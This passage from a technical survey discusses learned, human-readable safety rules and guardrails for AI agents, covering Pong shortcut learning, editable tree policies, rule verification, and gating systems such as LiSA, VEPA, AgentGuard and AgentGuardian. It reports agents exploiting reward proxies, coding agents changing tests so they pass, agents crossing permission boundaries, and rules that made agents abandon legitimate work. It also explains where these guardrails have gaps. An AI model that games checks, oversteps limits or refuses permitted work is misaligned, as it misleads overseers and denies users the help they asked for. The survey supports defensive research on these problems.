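| Plain white boxes where the objects are | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| A symbolic list of objects and their properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The network with the symbolic list lost every point to an opponent that stood still, while the performance of the one that saw the objects as pixels on a black background barely dropped. The researchers suggest that image networks rely on local patterns, which would favour the ball because it is the object that touches the agent's paddle. Blacking out the background did not help consistently in other games. In Pong, symbols did not prevent the shortcut, but they let researchers find it in a tree and remove it.

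### Editing a policy by hand

Delfosse and colleagues made their trees with VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. VIPER turns a neural policy into a decision tree so that a program can verify it. VIPER imitates the neural policy in repeated rounds, as NDPS did in the racing simulator, but gives more weight to situations where a bad move would do the most harm.

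VIPER's trees can grow very large. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out that a person can trace any single decision through a deep tree but cannot do the whole calculation in their head. The paper's method limits the size of the tree, allows tests that compare two quantities (such as the heights of the paddle and the ball), and prints the result as a short Python program.

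Their program for Pong had six tests, one of which used the opponent's height, and scored 15.5. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test without retraining. The edited program did as well as before on the normal game, and its score no longer dropped when the opponent stood still. The old threshold probably still worked because the opponent and the ball had been at almost identical heights in training.

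The owner of the office computer could repair rule A (block deletions outside the temporary folder) in the same way, by replacing `in_temp` with `has_backup` to get rule B. Both rules fit her eight labelled actions, so she has to test the edit on deletions where the two rules disagree.

Kohler and colleagues also edited a program for Seaquest, a submarine game. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game awards points for shooting enemies and none for picking up a diver. The clue to the problem was that divers were not among the quantities that mattered most in the program. Kohler and colleagues added a line at the top that sends the submarine up when there is a diver. This raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%. A line at the top overrides everything below it, including any moves that avoid sharks, so an edit like this needs its own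 tests.

Corrections can introduce new proxies. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent an extra reward based on its distance to the two flags it was supposed to ski between. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

### Checking a rule against a requirement

To verify rule A, a program adds the negation of a requirement to it and looks for a contradiction. Under the closed-world assumption, the rule is a complete definition of "unsafe":

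unsafe(x) ⇔ deletes(x) ∧ ¬in_temp(x)

The symbols ⇔, ∧ and ¬ mean "exactly when", "and" and "not". The table checks this definition against two requirements.

| Step | "Never block a read" | "Block every unbacked deletion" |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the opposite | some action r is a read and is unsafe | some action d deletes a file with no backup and is not unsafe |
| Apply rule A | r deletes a file outside the temporary folder | d's file must be in the temporary folder |
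| Compare with the known facts | a read never deletes anything | nothing rules this out |
| Result | contradiction, so rule A passes | no contradiction, so rule A fails and d is the counterexample |

Rule B passes the second check. If d deletes a file and is not unsafe, rule B implies that the file has a backup, which contradicts the assumption that it has none.

Rule A passes the first check only because the background knowledge includes the fact that a read never deletes anything. A script, however, could read a file and then delete it. If the designer left that fact out, the program would return such a script as a counterexample, and the owner would have to decide whether she minds the rule blocking it. The background facts therefore need as much scrutiny as the rule.

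If she had stated only the first requirement, rule A would have passed, and the agent could still delete the only copy of a draft in the temporary folder. She needs both kinds of requirement because a rule that allows everything would pass a check that reads are never blocked, and a rule that blocks everything would pass a check that files without a backup are never deleted. Even with both kinds, she can check the rule only against requirements she has thought of.

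A program can partly get around this by searching for an action on which two rules disagree, instead of checking one rule against a requirement. The owner then only has to say which verdict is right. With 24 yes-or-no predicates there are about 16.8 million combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Rules with recursion or numerical thresholds need cleverer methods. None of these checks tests the detectors.

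### Do readers notice mistakes?

In one small experiment with 16 people, reading an ILP program let participants apply a concept they had been unable to work out for themselves, though more complex programs were harder to apply. The result is encouraging, but a person can apply a rule correctly without noticing that it is the wrong rule.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the model's formula, and the model used either two features or eight.

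People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped them. The first experiment ended with two odd apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for these were much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who couldn't.

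In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers think the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment they were evaluating.

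The participants were members of the public who judged one price at a time, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula, so an engineer who audits a whole rule may do better. The results apply more directly to someone who approves an agent's actions one by one with the rule on the screen. That person should probably judge each action before looking at the rule, and the software should flag unusual combinations of facts.

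More recent studies of readable rules have mostly collected opinions. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy. Participants rated the team's own tree programs highest for understanding and trust, but they had been told they did not have to read the policies carefully. The practitioners who preferred AutoSpec's rules did not have to find faults either. The people who discovered the Pong shortcut had built the agent, so it is unclear how often an ordinary reviewer would have noticed it.

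### Long rules, invented predicates and rival explanations

False alarms are easier to find in a long rule set than missed hazards. Any clause of a safety rule can block an action on its own, so a reader who finds one clause that blocks a safe action has found a false alarm. To show that the rules miss a hazard, the reader has to check that none of them covers it. With a set of 15 rules, like the one World2Rules learned, software can check this more reliably than a person. Learned programs like the one for Seaquest are harder to read because each line applies only if none of the lines above it applies.

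Invented predicates bring a different risk. Suppose a learner returns this rule for the office computer:

```
unsafe(X) :- deletes(X), not inv1(X).
inv1(X) :- in_temp(X).
inv1(X) :- has_backup(X).
```

The learned rule fits all eight actions. Someone might rename `inv1` to `replaceable` to make the rule easier to read, and its first line would then forbid deleting anything that is not replaceable. The owner would probably approve that line without looking further, but she should read the definition of `replaceable` first, because it covers every file in the temporary folder, including the only copy of a draft.

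A reader also can't judge how important a concept is from how often it comes up. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) grouped positions in a small version of the board game Go into 64 machine-made concepts, then replaced the moves for one concept at a time with random ones. Randomising moves for the most common concept, which covered 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by 9 percentage points, while doing so for a concept that covered only 15% lowered it from 100% to 52%. These concepts were clusters with no written definition, unlike ILP's invented predicates, but the same test would work on a safety rule. A reader could remove a clause and check which hazards the rule no longer catches.

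Even a short rule with familiar predicates is only one possible explanation of the labels. Several models can be about equally accurate but imply different explanations. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses disagree about the same event. Rules A and B are an example, as are the two kinds of Pong agent. An owner who sees only rule A may accept the folder as her reason because it fits everything she remembers labelling. This is another argument for a learner that returns every rule tied for the best score.

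### A procedure for reading a rule

The owner can take the conditions of a rule one at a time:

1. Ask why the condition should matter, and write down the answer without using the name of the predicate.
2. Look for two labelled examples that differ only in this condition and have different labels. If there are none, some other rule fits the examples equally well without using the condition at all.
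3. Make up a case where the condition holds but the reason doesn't, and another where the reason holds but the condition doesn't.
4. Label both cases before looking at what the rule does with them.
5. If the rule disagrees, edit it or add the cases to the examples and learn again. Then rerun the old cases as well as the new ones.

In the office example, step 2 supports "deletes". Deleting the payroll ledger (d1) and reading the price list (r1) have the same entries for folder and backup but different labels, so every rule that fits has to take deletion into account. No such pair exists for the folder or for the backup, which tells her that the labels support neither condition over the other. Step 3 might produce these cases:

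| Condition | Reason | Condition without the reason | Reason without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the temporary folder (rule A) | someone still needs the file | a spare copy left on the desktop | the only copy of a draft, saved in the temporary folder |
| No backup (rule B) | nobody could get the file back | an installer that anyone can download again | a file whose backup is empty |
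| Deletes (both rules) | the contents disappear | deleting a shortcut that points to a file | overwriting a document |

The third column lists cases that are false alarms if the rule's other condition also holds, and the last column lists missed hazards. The owner may decide to accept that rule B blocks the deletion of an installer, but she would need a better detector to handle an empty backup and another clause to handle overwriting.

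This procedure starts from the rule's conditions, so it can miss hazards unrelated to them. To find those, she can list the actions she most wants the agent to avoid and search the rule for each one. For example, if she is worried that the agent might email the payroll ledger to a stranger, she will find that neither rule mentions email.

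## Deciding when a rule may act, and withdrawing it

Someone who has read and tested a learned rule still has to decide whether it should write to a log, require a person's approval, or block actions on its own. One approach is to give a rule more power as evidence for it builds up and reduce that power if later evidence is unfavourable. This approach depends on what the system counts as evidence.

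### Turning reported mistakes into rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that learns from the mistakes its users report. A fixed language model decides whether to allow or refuse each action. At the end of each day, a stronger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules in plain language, each recommending either allowing or refusing. One rule permits people in confidential roles to share information that is already public.

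Broad rules go wrong where similar cases have different right answers. For example, it may be fine to tell a colleague about a meeting but not about a client's insurance. LiSA groups similar past cases and looks for groups that contain both "allow" and "refuse" labels. For each such group, it writes narrow rules for allowing and for refusing that list the features separating the two. One published pair of rules, about telling people that a friend attended a lecture, separates public talks from events held by fringe groups, which seems reasonable. But it also lists as a difference that one person "expressed concern" and another "shared her growing fears", which is probably a coincidence of wording.

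When a new action arrives, LiSA finds the stored rules closest to it in meaning and adds at most two broad and two narrow ones to the guardrail model's instructions. The model decides whether each rule applies and then gives its answer. If no stored rule qualifies, the model answers without any.

### A score that rises with evidence

A broad rule reaches the model only if it passes a gate. LiSA starts by treating every value of the rule's accuracy θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s confirmations (cases whose correct label matches the rule's recommendation) and c contradictions, the distribution of θ is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The rule's score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that θ has a 5% chance of falling below. With no contradictions, the probability that θ is below x is x^(s+1), so the score is 0.05^(1/(s+1)).

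| Confirmations, with no contradictions | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 28 | 0.90 |
| 58 | 0.95 |
| 298 | 0.99 |

Raw accuracy would be 100% in every row except the first. A rule first passes LiSA's default threshold of 0.55 after five confirmations, or after seven if it also has one contradiction. This threshold is low, because after five confirmations there is still a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that the rule's true accuracy is below 90%.

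In VEPA, which tests its rules on each new batch of actions before learning from it, Nguyen and colleagues use the median of the same distribution. A rule may act once the median estimate of its error rate is at most 5%, which takes 13 cases without a contradiction. At that point there is a 49% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Using the more cautious 5% quantile would reduce that chance to at most 5%, but would take 58 such cases.

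### How much the gate helps

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in a simulation built from three benchmarks about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. The simulation ran for five or ten days, with 50 or 60 cases a day, and after each day LiSA received the correct labels for the cases it had got wrong. The test cases came from separate scenarios. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing on the final day.

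| Method | Accurate reports | 20% of reports mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Rival that stores past cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| Rival that stores broad rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| LiSA, gating on raw accuracy | not reported | 0.883 |
| LiSA without the gate | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA without narrow rules | 0.931 | not reported |

With accurate reports, the narrow rules mattered much more than the gate. With a fifth of the reports mislabelled, removing the gate lowered F1 by 0.063. Gating on raw accuracy recovered less than half of that loss, because a rule with a single confirmation has perfect accuracy. The two gates differed by 0.034, only slightly more than the variation between runs, with five runs of each. The benefit of having some gate is therefore clearer than the benefit of this particular one.

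The narrow rules bypass the gate. A group needs only one case of each label to produce such a rule, so a single wrong report next to a similar correct one can create one. The wrong labels in the experiment were also random, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be wrong in systematic ways. For example, if the owner of the office computer labels actions from an incomplete backup list, her reports could confirm a bad rule.

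### What counts as a confirmation

The gate treats each confirmation as a test of the rule, but in LiSA many are not. A new rule starts with one confirmation for every report in that day's batch whose correct label matches the rule's, whatever the report was about. Suppose a batch has nine reports, and eight are about actions the guardrail should have allowed. A new rule that allows sharing public information then starts with eight confirmations and one contradiction. That is enough to pass the gate, even if only one of the nine reports involved public information.

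When LiSA merges similar rules, it adds their counts, so one report can count more than once. The published rule about public information has 170 confirmations. The longest simulations had only 500 cases, and the unadapted guardrail would have got roughly 90 of them wrong, so the 170 probably include repeats.

VEPA's rules are executable, so a program can check which past cases each one covers. After an edit, VEPA scores the rule from scratch on all past cases, including the mistakes that prompted the edit. An edited rule can therefore gain authority without getting any new cases right. A stricter system would count only cases that arrived after the rule's last edit.

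Even 58 properly counted confirmations from ordinary use provide little evidence about rare cases. Suppose one in a hundred of the deletions that rule A blocks (those outside the temporary folder) involves a file with a backup. The chance that 58 such deletions include no backed-up file is 56%. Rule A could easily reach a score of 0.95 before a backed-up file revealed its false alarms, and rule B (block deletions of files with no backup) would get the same score from the same 58 deletions.

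A blocking rule's score measures how often its alarms are right but doesn't count the hazards it misses. Rule A doesn't apply to the only copy of a draft in the temporary folder, so losing that draft would not count against it. No case would ever contradict Rule C, which lists four unsafe deletions. The score is also only useful if future cases resemble past ones, so a new backup schedule can make all 58 confirmations irrelevant.

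The people who supply the labels may not be reviewing the actions closely either. Ma and colleagues suggest using people's decisions to approve or reject an agent's borderline actions as labels. But *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a finding that users approve 93% of permission prompts. If users approved prompts at that rate without reading them, a rule that permits some action would have a 70% chance of getting five approvals in a row, which is enough to pass LiSA's gate.

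### Advice and enforcement

Passing the gate puts a LiSA rule into the model's instructions, but the model may still disregard it. The rules in *AgentGuard* are also instructions. Each has four main parts:

- When: the task calls for a bug fix and a test exposes the bug.
- Do not: change the test so that it passes.
- Unless: the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.

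Dai and Wang required every rule to be based on evidence from a recorded failure but set no minimum amount, and none of the rules went through a trial period. Reviewers judged that the rules prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 of 300 runs, introduced it in seven, and caused some legitimate work to be lost in 55. In 33 of the 100 test tasks, abnormal behaviour occurred both with and without the rules.

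Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites research by Zhang and others in which randomly chosen rules helped coding agents about as much as rules people selected. Dai and Wang did not compare their 15 rules with random ones, so any reminder to be careful might have produced some of the improvement.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a file of written rules with an enforcement gate, a program that stops forbidden actions. Coding agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 steps that had a gate, and the gate blocked all five attempts. Five is a small number, and all the attempts came from one agent, but the gate's ability to block an action does not depend on which model is acting. By contrast, the rules file lowered one agent's score on hidden tests by a third and changed the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points.

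### Learning what to permit

The similarly named *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) enforces its rules and learns them from normal behaviour instead of failures. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues recorded 60 normal runs of each of two applications. For each tool, AgentGuardian works out which inputs the tool received, at what times of day, and which other tools the agent had used first. It treats anything outside these patterns as a violation.

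In tests, AgentGuardian caught 18 of 20 violations and wrongly rejected eight of 80 normal runs. With so few violations, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. Some of the violations were also easy to spot, such as an email address with two @ signs.

Permissions learned this way reflect whatever the recorded runs had in common. One published rule lets an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, because that is when people happened to use it. The rule's path pattern covers two folders, `Cars` and `AI`, but also includes a third option that matches any path without spaces, so the agent may read text files in other folders too. Although the pattern is short enough to read, Abaev and colleagues mistakenly describe the rule as limiting the agent to text files in those two folders.

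Using fewer examples made the permissions looser. Patterns learned from ten runs accepted almost any input because the program generalised too far. The method also assumes that nobody misuses the agent during recording. If someone does, the learned permissions may allow that misuse. Reviewers can remove unusual inputs before learning, but this may also remove rare legitimate ones.

### What hand-written checks leave over

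Many requirements don't have to be learned from examples. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) collected 126 requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%). Eighty-eight of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

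When agents had the requirements only as instructions, they broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. The checks prevented all such violations by design. Task success did not fall in any comparison, and it rose significantly in some. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message from a blocked action helps the agent find a permitted alternative.

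The other 33 requirements mostly concern tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common-sense judgements, such as whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. Many of these would be hard for ILP too, because someone would first have to build reliable detectors for conditions like "explicitly asked".

Learned rules are more useful where nobody has written down a requirement. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, and 85% of them contained no requirement precise enough to check. The 74% figure therefore describes requirements that a person or a language model had already put into words. The owner of the office computer should write rule B by hand as soon as she can state it.

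### Thresholds and defaults

A rule that blocks deletions needs less evidence than one that allows them. Suppose the owner considers wrongly allowing a deletion 19 times as bad as wrongly blocking one. Blocking is then better whenever a deletion has more than a one in 20 chance of being unsafe. A blocking rule with one confirmed incident scores 0.22, so she could let it act at once. A rule that allows deletions should score at least 0.95, which takes 58 confirmations.

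LiSA and VEPA both allow separate thresholds, but the main experiments used equal ones. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that separate thresholds control the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Equal thresholds can be a problem for rare hazards because, under VEPA's default, a blocking rule supported by two recorded incidents would stay inactive until 11 more occurred.

The designer must also choose what happens when no active rule applies. For example, if the agent is about to email the payroll ledger to a stranger, neither rule A nor rule B covers the action.

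| Default | What happens to the email | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | the agent sends it | new kinds of hazard get through |
| Block, as in AgentGuardian | the agent cannot send it | unfamiliar but legitimate work stops too |
| Let a language model judge, as in LiSA and VEPA's combined version | depends on the model | decisions are less predictable |
| Ask a person | it waits for the owner | frequent prompts encourage careless approval |

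The default can vary with the action. The owner might allow the agent to read ordinary files, require approval for sending anything outside the office, and block permanent deletions. She should also check whether a learned permission can bypass another safeguard. In VEPA, the language model judges only the actions that no active rule covers, so a faulty permission can let through an action that the model would have stopped.

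### Logging before blocking

A rule can run for a while without blocking anything, recording what it would have blocked. Hong and colleagues used their checks this way to count violations by agents without a guardrail. The owner could do the same with a new rule and review each alarm. If the rule raised no alarm on 149 independent safe actions, she could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below 2% for actions of that kind.

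She would also have to check a sample of the actions the rule allowed, because a log of alarms leaves out missed hazards. The log also can't show how the agent would react to a block. It might find a safe alternative, or it might abandon legitimate work, as the coding agent with AgentGuard's rules sometimes did. She could test this by letting the rule block actions on a copy of the files.

Logging alone is unsuitable when a single mistake would do permanent damage, because the agent carries out the action while the rule is still being tested. In such cases the rule should hold the action until someone has reviewed it.

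### Exceptions and withdrawal

An exception widens what the agent may do, so it needs closer review than a new prohibition. Rule A in effect bans deletion except in the temporary folder, and every file without a backup that it lets the agent delete falls under that exception. The "unless" parts of AgentGuard's rules carry a similar risk, because the agent itself judges whether the change was requested in the task. Before approving an exception, a reviewer can look for the worst action it would permit. *Agent Gym* also checks whether a new rule overlaps with existing ones before saving it.

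A system could automatically suspend a rule that permits an action after one serious mistake, because this reduces what the system may do. Removing a rule that blocks an action lets the system do more, as adding a permission does, so the system could require a person's approval first.

An evidence gate may be slow to withdraw a rule with a long record. At LiSA's default threshold, a rule with 58 confirmations would fail the gate only after 34 contradictions in a row. VEPA's stricter threshold would suspend it after three. If LiSA counted only the latest 20 cases, it would fail after six.

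Changes such as a new tool, a different backup schedule, an update to the code behind a predicate, or a new language model inside the agent should prompt a review before any mistakes appear. A rise in the number of blocks that people overturn, or in the share of actions that no rule covers, is also a warning.

A rule may also become unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures of AI agents in one repository, with and without the fixes that followed them. An agent running on a current model finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not recur even without the fix. But each condition had only three runs, and three runs without a failure are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 63%. Such evidence might justify dropping a rule about punctuation, but not one that stops an agent from wiping unsaved work.

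In *Agent Gym*, people can switch a rule off without deleting it, and the system backs up the whole rule set before every change. With a similar switch, the owner could return a doubtful rule to logging only and see whether it would still have caught anything.
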